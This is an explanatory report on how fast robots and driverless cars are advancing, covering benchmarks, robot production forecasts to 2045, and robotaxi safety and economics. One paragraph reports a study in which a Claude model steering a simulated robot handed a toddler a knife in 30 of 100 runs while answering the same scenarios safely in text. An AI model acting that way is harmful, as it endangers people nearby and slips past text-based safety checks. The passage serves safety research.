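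Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers a wider range of work, in simulation. Each language model controlled a virtual humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands in ten household and light industrial tasks. It had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. Ten scored attempts followed, each with a new room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

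Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts at using an abacus, playing a toy piano and fitting a part to a cart, but in only 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but the models did worst at ordinary chores. Across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. Because the rooms changed each time, this test comes closer than the factory trial to working in a stranger's home.

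Real robots are improving quickly too. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on a two-armed robot, running each of 16 tasks 30 times. In two months the best score rose from GPT-6 Astra's 19.6% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 41.2%, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 of their attempts.

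The speed of physical trials limits how fast robots can learn by trial and error. XDOF's six workstations can run 480 trials in a day, and people then label the mistakes. A mathematics agent with a proof checker can make that many attempts without anyone having to reset equipment between them.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index. The index is based on the odds that the leading model outscores π0, the best robot model of October 2024, on the same test. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks from September 2026. The index exaggerates practical progress, because a model can beat an older model almost every time and still fail at most of the tasks. Playground's other figures are more modest. On five benchmarks tracked since January 2025, the best model succeeded at least 80% of the time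 on a quarter of the tasks in August 2026, and on 43% of them three months later.

The best language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, taking about 30 minutes and $115 of computing for each success. Playground calculated that if the pace of improvement since September lasted another year, the model would finish nine in ten, taking about three minutes and $12 for each. At the slower pace before September, it would finish about a quarter. The faster forecast rests on only three months of data. Playground also suspects that the jump came from AI companies training their general models specifically for robots, and the first round of such training may bring gains that later rounds can't repeat. Specialised robot models have stayed on the slower trend.

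### Fifty steps in a row

A robot that gets almost every step right can still fail at most jobs. If a job has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finishing without an error is:

P = p^n

A robot that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 95%. Clearing a kitchen after dinner can easily take 50 steps, so a robot that drops or misplaces one object in a hundred would leave something wrong on about two evenings out of five.

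Robots can also notice a failure and try again. Google trained its planning model for this, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy at finding the moment in a video when a key event happens, such as a cup becoming full. Suppose, as a rough guide, that a robot notices 90% of its failures and gets one more try at each. A step then succeeds with probability p + 0.9p(1 − p):

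| Success rate per step | 50 steps, no retries | 50 steps, one retry after a noticed failure |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 13.0% | 76.1% |
| 99% | 60.5% | 94.7% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.5% |

Noticing failures and trying again helps about as much as making the robot ten times more reliable. But the table assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. That may not be true, since the RoboColiseum robot kept repeating the same failed movement. Trying again also can't fix some failures, such as a broken glass.

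A robot's mistakes can do more harm than leaving a job unfinished. Bhamidipaty and colleagues had five Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday scenes designed to bring out failures. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the robot bring a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The models almost always behaved safely when given the same situations as written questions, so the usual text-based safety tests would have missed the problem.

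How much a robot's failures matter depends on whether someone is nearby to fix them. Suppose a factory robot handles 120 parts an hour and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure. If the robot succeeds 96% of the time, it fails about five times an hour, and one person can look after six robots. At 99%, one person can look after 25, and at 99.9%, 250. These are upper limits, because robots sometimes fail at the same time and some failures take longer to fix. Even so, a factory can hand over most of its physical work to robots long before they can run without supervision.

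A robot in a home has much less room for error. If it takes a step every ten seconds, it makes 2,880 steps in an eight-hour day. To have a 99% chance of getting through that day without an uncorrected error, it would need to average no more than one such error in about 290,000 steps. No current test comes close to measuring an error rate that low. A remote operator could help correct errors, but this would let a stranger see inside the house.

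XDOF's scores give a rough idea of how far robots have to go. To get from a 41.2% success rate (odds of 0.70 to 1) to 99.9% (999 to 1), a robot's odds of success would have to double about 10.5 times. The odds doubled about every 40 days between the two Astra models, and at that pace the robot would reach 99.9% in early 2028. If they doubled every five months, as Playground's different measure did for two years, it would get there in 2031. It would miss 2045 only if each doubling took more than about 20 months on average.

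Progress could slow that much. The last failures are usually the rarest and strangest ones, and 16 tasks on a workbench leave out most of what a plumber or a nurse does. But progress could also slow considerably and still be fast enough, so by 2045 robots will likely be able to do most of the physical tasks of the mid-2020s in factories, warehouses and other places where a person can step in. Unsupervised work in unfamiliar homes is plausible by then, but there have been too few tests in real homes to call it likely.

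## How many robots are built, and what the trend gives for 2045

The number of robots limits how much work they can do, however skilled they become. The most reliable counts cover industrial robots, mostly the programmable arms that weld, lift and assemble in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, published its latest count in September 2026. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

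### Factory robots

China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. In 2024 it installed 295,000 of the 542,000 robots installed worldwide, according to I-Connect007. That leaves about 247,000 for the rest of the world in both years, so all of the net growth came from China. Installations rose 12% in the United States but fell 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. Chinese carmakers installed 78,900 robots, 38% more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (Global Times, 2026).

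The IFR measures how automated a country is by its robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. I-Connect007 gives 1,220 for South Korea, 449 for Germany, 446 for Japan and 166 for China. Western Europe had 267 in 2024, North America 204 and Asia 131, according to the IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*. China would need about seven times as many robots per employee to match South Korea, so it could keep installing them for many years before it ran out of places to put them.

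If the world's stock of industrial robots keeps growing at 9% a year, it will reach 5 million × 1.09²⁰, or about 28 million, by the end of 2045. That is one robot for every 125 of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. Growth of 7% would give 19 million robots, and growth of 11% would give 40 million.

No obvious limit rules out these figures. If about 500 million people work in manufacturing in 2045, 28 million robots would mean 560 per 10,000 workers, which is above Germany's density today and less than half of South Korea's. But the IFR expects slower growth. It forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, a rise of about 7% a year. If installations kept growing at that rate and each robot lasted twelve years, about 21 million would be in use in 2045.

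The IFR's last forecast was for 575,000 installations in 2025, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026*, and the result was at least 4% higher. An error that small hardly matters for 2045, but a long slump in Chinese investment would matter much more, because no other large market is growing fast enough to make up for it.

### Robots in shops, hospitals and homes

Professional service robots carry goods, clean floors and guide visitors. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 of them in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to the IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Transport and logistics robots made up 47% of these sales. Suppliers also sold 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly simple household machines, in one year, which is almost seven times the number of industrial robots in operation. The IFR warns that these figures come from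 a sample of 238 suppliers and do not cover the whole industry.

If dominance means being present everywhere, consumer robots are the quickest route to it. Their sales grew 37% in 2025, but at that rate, annual sales in 2045 would be about two robots for every person alive. At a more ordinary 10%, sales would reach 230 million in 2045. If each robot lasted five years, nearly a billion would be in use, about one for every ten people. Most would probably be vacuum cleaners and similar machines, so people would see robots all the time without depending on them much.

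### Why the humanoid counts disagree

Humanoids are a tiny part of the total, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. For 2025, the IFR found only about 7,000, while the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), and IDC counted 18,000 (CGTN, 2026).

Counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more:

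| Who counted | What they counted | Humanoids shipped | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 | GDN Online |
| Counterpoint Research | World | over 22,000 | Counterpoint Research (2026) |
| IDC | World | nearly 25,000 | Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | over 30,000 | ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) |
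| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | China | over 40,000 | Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* |

Counterpoint then counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026, bringing its nine-month total to over 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The Committee of 100, a Chinese industry body, claims more robots from one country in six months than Counterpoint counted worldwide in nine.

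Estimates differ partly because they define "humanoid" differently. The IFR's count of 7,000 includes only robots taller than 140 cm and leaves out consumer and military models. Robots without legs can qualify, according to Reuters's *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The height rule excludes many of the best-selling models. Of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped in 2025, only 1,300 were full-size.

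Counts can also differ because some include every robot built, while others include only those shipped or sold. Unitree, the second-largest maker, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. The choice changes Unitree's total by about a tenth, far too little to explain a gap of nearly two to one.

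The remaining possibility is that Counterpoint missed many small makers. China has more than 200 humanoid companies, and Counterpoint attributes 86% of world shipments in the first half, or about 19,000 robots, to the top five. If that is right, the other companies must have shipped about 21,000 for the Committee's total to be correct, seven times Counterpoint's figure for them. A looser definition that included small educational robots could explain a number that high. But the Committee did not disclose how it counted, as 廖 points out, and it has a reason to prefer a large figure.

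Counterpoint's number is the better starting point, partly because the accounts of UBTECH, a maker of factory humanoids, support it. Counterpoint credits UBTECH with about 970 robots in the first half of the year, and the company reported selling 921 full-size ones. A total of about 50,000 for 2026 is therefore reasonable, though the real figure could easily be a fifth higher or lower.

### Who buys humanoids

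Most humanoids do not yet replace workers. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and producing training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Reception and guide work took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. IDC (2026) found an even smaller share in ordinary work, with over 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

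Counterpoint's shares imply that about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months. At the rate the IFR forecasts for 2026, factories would have installed around 80 ordinary industrial robots for each of those humanoids in the same period. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers are running trials with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids in their plants.

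Service work is growing fastest. AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks in China by the end of 2026, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), and Galbot's robots have moved from trials to regular work in pharmacies. UBTECH's share of the market rose from 4.4% in the first half to 19.8% in the third quarter, partly because of a new line of robots that deal with visitors. World shipments in the third quarter were higher than the average for the first two quarters, and UBTECH accounted for about half of the increase.

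The buyers matter for the forecast because some of this demand may not last. A laboratory that buys fifty humanoids to record training data is betting that humanoids will later be useful. Factories will buy many more if that bet is right, but otherwise even the laboratory will stop buying. Investors are already more cautious, with investment in the sector falling from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October, according to Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026).

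### Nineteen more years of growth

Counterpoint expects shipments to roughly triple in 2026, so doubling every year after that would be a slowdown. The table starts from 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and applies a steady growth rate until 2045. It assumes each robot lasts ten years and the world has 9.5 billion people in 2045.

| Yearly growth | Built in 2045 | In use in 2045 | People per humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
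| 20% | 1.6 million | 8 million | 1,200 |
| 30% | 7.3 million | 29 million | 320 |
| 37% | 20 million | 70 million | 135 |
| 50% | 111 million | 327 million | 29 |
| 100% | 26 billion | 52 billion | 0.2 |

The last row is impossible, since factories would be building almost three humanoids a year for every person. The others need a comparison with products that did become common. Over nineteen years of early growth, three of them managed very similar rates:

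| Product | Start | Nineteen years later | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars built in the United States | 4,200 (1900) | 1.65 million (1919) | 37% |
| Mobile phone subscriptions | 11 million (1990) | 4.6 billion (2009) | 37% |
| Solar panels installed in a year | 0.3 gigawatts (2000) | 115 gigawatts (2019) | 37% |

The match is partly luck, because other starting years would give different rates. American factories built about 43,000 cars in 1907, close to the number of humanoids today, and 3.7 million in 1926, which is growth of 26% a year. Output peaked in 1929 and did not pass that level again until 1949. These are also three of the most successful products in history, and people stopped buying many more new machines than succeeded like this. Growth of 37% a year would therefore be hard for humanoids to achieve, and 50% a year for nineteen years would be faster than any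 of the three.

If 2 billion people do mainly physical work, and dominance in work means machines taking over half of it, robots would have to replace a billion workers. A robot that worked as fast as a person, almost around the clock, could replace about three full-time workers, so this would take about 330 million robots. That is almost exactly the number in use in the 50% row. At 37% growth, humanoids would reach that number around 2050. Fewer robots would be needed if specialised machines did much of the work, as harvesters and conveyor belts already do, and more if robots stayed slower than people.

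### What each doubling does to the price

Products usually get cheaper as factories make more of them. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. This pattern is called the experience curve:

C(x) = C₀ (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units ever built, C₀ is the cost when that total was x₀, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2^(−b), so b is about 0.32 for a 20% cut. The cost of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% per doubling for decades.

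The average humanoid costs about $24,000, but prices vary widely. The average comes from IDC's figures for 2025, which show $440 million of revenue from 18,000 robots, and Unitree's prospectus gives about the same average price. Unitree's cheapest model starts at $4,900 and its larger H2 at $29,900, according to Modern Robotics. UBTECH took in about $94,000, including services, for each full-size robot it sold in the first half of 2026.

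By the end of 2026, makers will have built about 70,000 humanoids in total. At 30% growth, they would have built 31.5 million by the end of 2045, which is nearly nine doublings. If the average price falls by 20% with each doubling, it would drop to about $3,400, and if it falls by 10%, to about $9,500. Nobody has enough data yet to say which rate applies to humanoids. Average prices can also mislead, because they fall whenever buyers switch to smaller robots, even if no robot has become cheaper to make.

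But the main obstacle for humanoids may be skill rather than price. A $24,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $2.40 an hour before electricity, repairs and supervision, far below wages in rich countries. If it could do a warehouse worker's job, companies would already be buying it in huge numbers. Instead, most humanoids still go to stages and laboratories. The experience curve describes only the cost of the hardware, not how skilled the robots are.

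### Joints, magnets and batteries

Every moving joint in a humanoid needs an actuator, usually an electric motor with precise gears and a sensor. A humanoid with 29 joints, not counting its fingers, needs 29 actuators, while a typical factory arm needs six. At 29 each, the 50,000 humanoids of 2026 need about 1.5 million actuators, around 40% as many as all that year's new industrial robots need. If humanoid production grows 30% a year, makers would need about 210 million actuators a year by 2045. At 50% growth, they would need about 3.2 billion. The magnets are the only rare part of an actuator, but the gears need accurate machining, so suppliers would first have to build many specialised factories.

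The strongest motors use magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal. If each robot contains 3 kg of these magnets, building 7.3 million robots a year would take about 22,000 tonnes. The world now makes roughly 250,000 tonnes a year, so mines and magnet factories could probably supply enough for that many robots. Building 111 million robots a year would take 333,000 tonnes, more than the world makes today, and makers of electric cars and wind turbines would be competing for the same material. Engineers could design motors with fewer magnets, but those motors would be heavier or less powerful.

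Batteries are much less of a problem. A humanoid with a 2 kilowatt-hour battery needs a thirtieth of the battery capacity of a 60 kilowatt-hour electric car, so 111 million robots would need the same capacity as 3.7 million such cars. People bought more than 17 million electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, in 2024.

Politics could restrict supply before materials do. Chinese makers account for about 95% of humanoid shipments, according to Koetsier. Modern Robotics reports that from 29 December 2026, China will require export licences for large legged robots and for robot joints and software. If officials refuse many licences, other countries will have to build their own supply chains, which would slow growth outside China for some years.

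### What the banks forecast

The largest forecasts come from banks, which can earn fees when robot makers sell shares and commissions when investors trade them. In January 2026, RBC Capital Markets projected a total addressable market of $9 trillion for humanoids by 2050, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026). A total addressable market is what customers would spend if everyone who could use the product bought it, so it is an upper limit on sales, not a forecast of them.

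If the $9 trillion is yearly spending, it would buy 375 million robots at today's average price, or about 2.6 billion at $3,400 each. The estimate makes sense only if output grows several thousandfold while prices hardly fall, or if most of the money is spent on software and services. Either is a strong assumption for a product that brought in $440 million in 2025.

Near-term forecasts, by contrast, have been too low. Morgan Stanley expected China to ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and, in June, to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). The forecast rose by a factor of 3.6 in half a year, so it is weak support for any number 24 years away.

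IDC forecasts that more than 510,000 robots will ship in 2030, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. To reach IDC's figure from 50,000 in 2026, shipments would have to grow about 79% a year. Bank of America's starting figure of 90,000 for 2026 looks too high, because makers would have to ship about 52,000 robots in the fourth quarter to reach it, more than three times as many as in the third.

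Even so, humanoids could do more than half of physical work by 2045, but only if production starts very fast and then grows for fifteen years at the pace of the most successful products. If makers built 510,000 humanoids in 2030 and production then grew 37% a year, about 200 million would be in use in 2045, short of the 330 million that half of all physical work might require. If they instead built the 1.2 million that Bank of America forecasts, the same growth would put about 480 million in use. This outcome is barely plausible on present trends, unless robots that help build other robots raise the growth rate.

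## Driverless vehicles: a test of earlier forecasts

Nobody can check the forecasts for humanoids yet, but similar forecasts for driverless cars can be tested because the dates that executives gave in the 2010s have passed. A driverless car is a robot that works among strangers, and companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on the technology since Google started its project in 2009. The cars now work in some cities, but they came years late and in far smaller numbers than their makers promised.

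SAE International, an engineering society, divides driving automation into six levels:

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency |
| 1 | A person, while the car either steers or controls its speed |
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to watch the road all the time |
| 3 | The car, in some conditions, but a person has to take over when it asks |
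| 4 | The car alone, within a set area or set conditions |
| 5 | The car alone, anywhere a person could drive |

Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, operate at level 4 automation. A level 2 system relies on a driver to catch its mistakes, so it can sell well even if it makes one every few hundred miles. The same system would soon hurt someone if it ran without a driver.

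### How a robotaxi drives

A typical robotaxi repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scan the surroundings.
2. The software compares the scan with a detailed stored map to work out where the car is, to within a few centimetres.
3. A machine-learning model picks out other vehicles, people, traffic lights and obstacles, and estimates how fast each is moving.
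4. A prediction model lists what each of them might do over the next few seconds, with a probability for each possibility.
5. A planner compares paths the car could take and chooses one.
6. A control program turns the wheel and works the brakes and motor.

In simplified form, the planner in step 5 looks for the path τ with the lowest expected cost:

J(τ) = Σ pₖ C(τ, k)

Here pₖ is the probability of each future k, and C is the penalty for taking path τ if that future happens, counting harm, broken traffic rules, discomfort and lost time. Suppose a pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping off the kerb. If the engineers count hitting someone as equal to losing 10 million seconds, keeping the same speed has an expected penalty of 100,000 seconds, while slowing down loses only three, so the car slows down.

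When no path looks safe, for example because a fire hose lies across the road, the car stops and sends its camera pictures to a remote worker, who can suggest a way round. The worker usually does not steer, because a delay in the mobile network could cause a crash.

Tesla relies on cameras, without lidar and with much less detailed maps. This makes its cars cheaper to build (刘, 2026, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*), but the software has to judge distances from pictures.

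### What executives promised

| Date | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Google's project, now called Waymo, took its first public passengers in 2017 with a person at the wheel, and opened rides without one to the public in 2020 |
| August 2013 | Nissan | Several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance that a person had to supervise |
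| August 2016 | Ford | Mass-produced cars with no steering wheel, working as taxis in 2021 | Ford and its partner Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing the software, in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, president of Lyft | Most Lyft rides driverless within five years, and private car ownership all but over in big US cities by 2025 | Neither happened |
| November 2017 | General Motors | A large robotaxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began paid driverless rides in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding them in 2024 |
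| April 2019 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had about 20 cars running without a supervisor in June 2026 |

The forecasters in the table had products and shares to sell, so they don't represent everyone who made a forecast. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, made a forecast in 2016 that has proved roughly right. He said the cars would start where the weather was good and the roads were easy, so the wait might be three years or thirty, depending on the place.

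The forecasts were much less accurate about the number of cars and trips than about dates. Brin's forecast was only about three years early if he meant a public service in one suburb. But in 2018 Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day. In October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars and gave more than half a million paid rides a week, or at least 71,000 a day, according to Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Waymo therefore had one-fifth of the 20,000 cars and gave perhaps a fourteenth of the million daily trips.

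### Why it took longer

The main reason is that driving is easy most of the time. In four cities that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied, human drivers had 4.06 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is one every 246,000 miles, or about 21 years of driving for an average American car. A prototype can therefore drive well for weeks and still be many times more dangerous than a person. Engineers still have to prepare it for many rare events, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, and they can't list them all in advance.

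Proving that a car is safe takes even longer than making it safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was less deadly than human drivers. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, a fleet that is just as dangerous has a chance of about e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a death. That chance falls to 5% when rn reaches 3. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

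Accidents also set back whole companies. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Arizona, and Uber sold its driverless division two years later. In 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the service never recovered. In 2026 Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

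Cost and permits added to the delay. One lidar unit on early prototypes cost about $75,000, several times the price of an ordinary car. Lidar prices have since fallen a great deal, but companies still need permission to operate in many places. California's regulator approved Waymo's latest expansion in the state only in August 2026.

### Waymo in late 2026

The most complete figures come from California, where operators have to report their trips. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the filings for the third quarter. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without passengers, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Waymo had put more cars on the road while demand was weak in July and August, and it may also have been preparing to open new areas.

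Remote workers helped the cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per 100 rides or once every 206 miles. If each request took two minutes, the requests would have taken about 59 hours of work a day, which eight people could cover in eight-hour shifts. Waymo needs more people than that because requests come in bunches and someone has to be ready to answer at once. Other workers clean, charge and repair the cars.

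Waymo's service covered 15 American cities by the autumn. Bloomberg's breakdown, reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), lists more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The service areas in the breakdown add up to roughly 1,600 square miles, and Waymo announced nearly 250 more in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The total is about 0.05 per cent of the country's land, but a much larger share of its population lives there.

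Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Its owner, Alphabet, includes Waymo in a group of smaller businesses called Other Bets. That group lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, according to Joshua Hong's Fortune article *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). If Waymo accounted for half of that loss, it lost roughly $160 per ride. Much of that money pays for research and new cities, so an extra ride in San Francisco costs far less. Still, the service depends on investors, who put in $16 billion in February and lent another $5 billion in October.

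### How safe the cars are

The best independent evidence is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The insurer-funded institute compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even tiny bumps to the government, while people often don't report them to anyone. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and kept only those that a person would normally report to the police.

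That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, which were compared with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate. With only 64 crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

The advantage also varied by place and type of crash. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Austin's rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% less common overall. The paper itself, *Rise of the machines*, reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

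Waymo's own figures are similar and cover many more miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) relays the company's September report that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. That is 841 fewer, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. Waymo compares its cars with people driving on surface streets, which is a fairer standard than all driving because freeways have fewer crashes per mile.

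The human drivers in all these studies include drunk, tired and teenage drivers in old cars. Waymo's lead over sober adults in new cars is probably smaller. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence, since human drivers would cause only about three in 271 million miles. But the evidence on ordinary and injury crashes is strong, and it shows that Waymo drives more safely than the average person in the places where it operates.

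### Tesla, China and trucks

Tesla's record is much shorter. In 2025 Musk planned to have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. In June 2026, 刘 found that Tesla had registered 42 in all of Texas, against Waymo's 577, and that only about 20 of Tesla's ran without a supervisor. The service has grown quickly since then. 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that by the end of September it had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or two million miles, with no supervisor in the car. Waymo drives that far in California in less than six days.

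In July, Tesla announced that its unsupervised cars had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, an average driver would have about a one-in-five chance of driving that far without a crash worth reporting. The claim is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if "notable" has a strict meaning.

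In September Tesla started using the Cybercab, a car it designed as a robotaxi, in Austin. The federal safety agency then sent Tesla 21 questions about how it had certified that the car meets federal standards.

China has the other large services. Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, provided 250,000 driverless rides in its best week of October 2025. Pony.ai, a smaller rival, planned to expand from about 1,000 cars at the end of 2025 to 3,000 at the end of 2026. Its finance chief told a newspaper that people focus too much on the price of the car, because charging, insurance, parking, repairs and remote staff also make up a large share of the cost.

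Driverless trucks are further behind than driverless cars. Motorways have no pedestrians, but a loaded truck needs much more room to stop than a car and does more damage if it can't. In May 2025 Aurora, an American company, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody driving. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, although the software kept driving. By October its trucks had covered about 100,000 driverless miles, less than a third of what Waymo's cars now drive in California in a day.

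### What has happened to drivers' pay

*Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports Gridwise data showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing is consistent with Waymo being a cause, but it is unlikely to be the only one. Waymo's California cars average about 24 rides a day each, so 900 cars in Los Angeles would provide roughly 22,000 rides a day. About 1,100 full-time drivers could provide as many at 20 rides a day each, and the region has tens of thousands of drivers. Weaker demand or more competition between drivers could also lower earnings. Because drivers are working fewer hours, lower total pay doesn't prove that they earn less per hour.

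The effect could become much larger if Waymo reaches its target of 20,000 cars. At 24 rides a day each, they would give about 175 million rides a year, or about 5% of the perhaps 3.5 billion ride-hailing trips Americans take annually. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts what share of these trips driverless vehicles would provide by 2030, and the median forecast was 20%. Reaching that share would require rides to quadruple again in the three years after 2027, growing about 59% a year. That would be possible if Waymo meets its target, but it set a target of the same size in 2018 and missed it.

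### If California's growth continued

Waymo's September rate in California comes to about 18.6 million rides a year. If that grew 50% a year, it would reach about 41 billion in 2045 (18.6 million × 1.5¹⁹). Americans made about 220 billion car trips in 2017, according to the federal travel survey, so 41 billion would be almost a fifth of that year's total.

But these are rides in California alone, and Californians probably make only about 25 billion car trips a year. The curve would pass that number in 2044, so growth has to slow before then. Robotaxis will run out of taxi passengers much earlier. To keep growing, they would have to replace trips people make in their own cars, and those trips cost little once someone has bought the car.

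Growth may already be slowing. Protests in Los Angeles held down ridership in the summer of 2025, though Hubbard considers September's 50% growth rate fairly free of that distortion. But September's weekly rides were only about 8% above the previous peak in April. If that pace continued, growth would be about 20% a year and the total in 2045 would be about 600 million rides, one-seventieth of the first answer. The freeway closure also held down ridership in those months, so the true trend is probably between 20% and 50% a year. New cities will also add rides that California's figures leave out.

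### How fast the cars on the road could change

Even if carmakers solved every technical problem tomorrow, the cars people already own would stay on the road for years. Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year and have roughly 290 million in use. Replacing them all takes 290 / 16, or about 18 years. The table shows how many driverless cars there would be at the end of 2045 if none wore out before then:

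| Driverless share of new vehicles | Driverless vehicles in 2045 | Share of all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| All of them from 2028 | 288 million | 99% |
| Rises evenly from none to all over 2030–2039 | 176 million | 61% |
| All of them from 2037 | 144 million | 50% |
| Rises evenly from none to all over 2035–2044 | 96 million | 33% |

For nearly every car to be driverless by 2045, nearly every new car would have to be driverless from the late 2020s, which will not happen. For just over half of cars to be driverless by then, the shift in sales could be much less extreme, but it would still have to be fast. By comparison, electric cars made up only about 8% of new American sales fourteen years after the first mass-market models appeared.

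A software update could shorten this process if cars already on the road had the right equipment. Tesla has 1.74 million subscribers to its supervised driving system, according to 苏, and more than three-quarters of its new North American cars come with a subscription. Some of those cars might later drive without supervision. Tesla said in 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, but Musk has since admitted that many of them will need a new computer.

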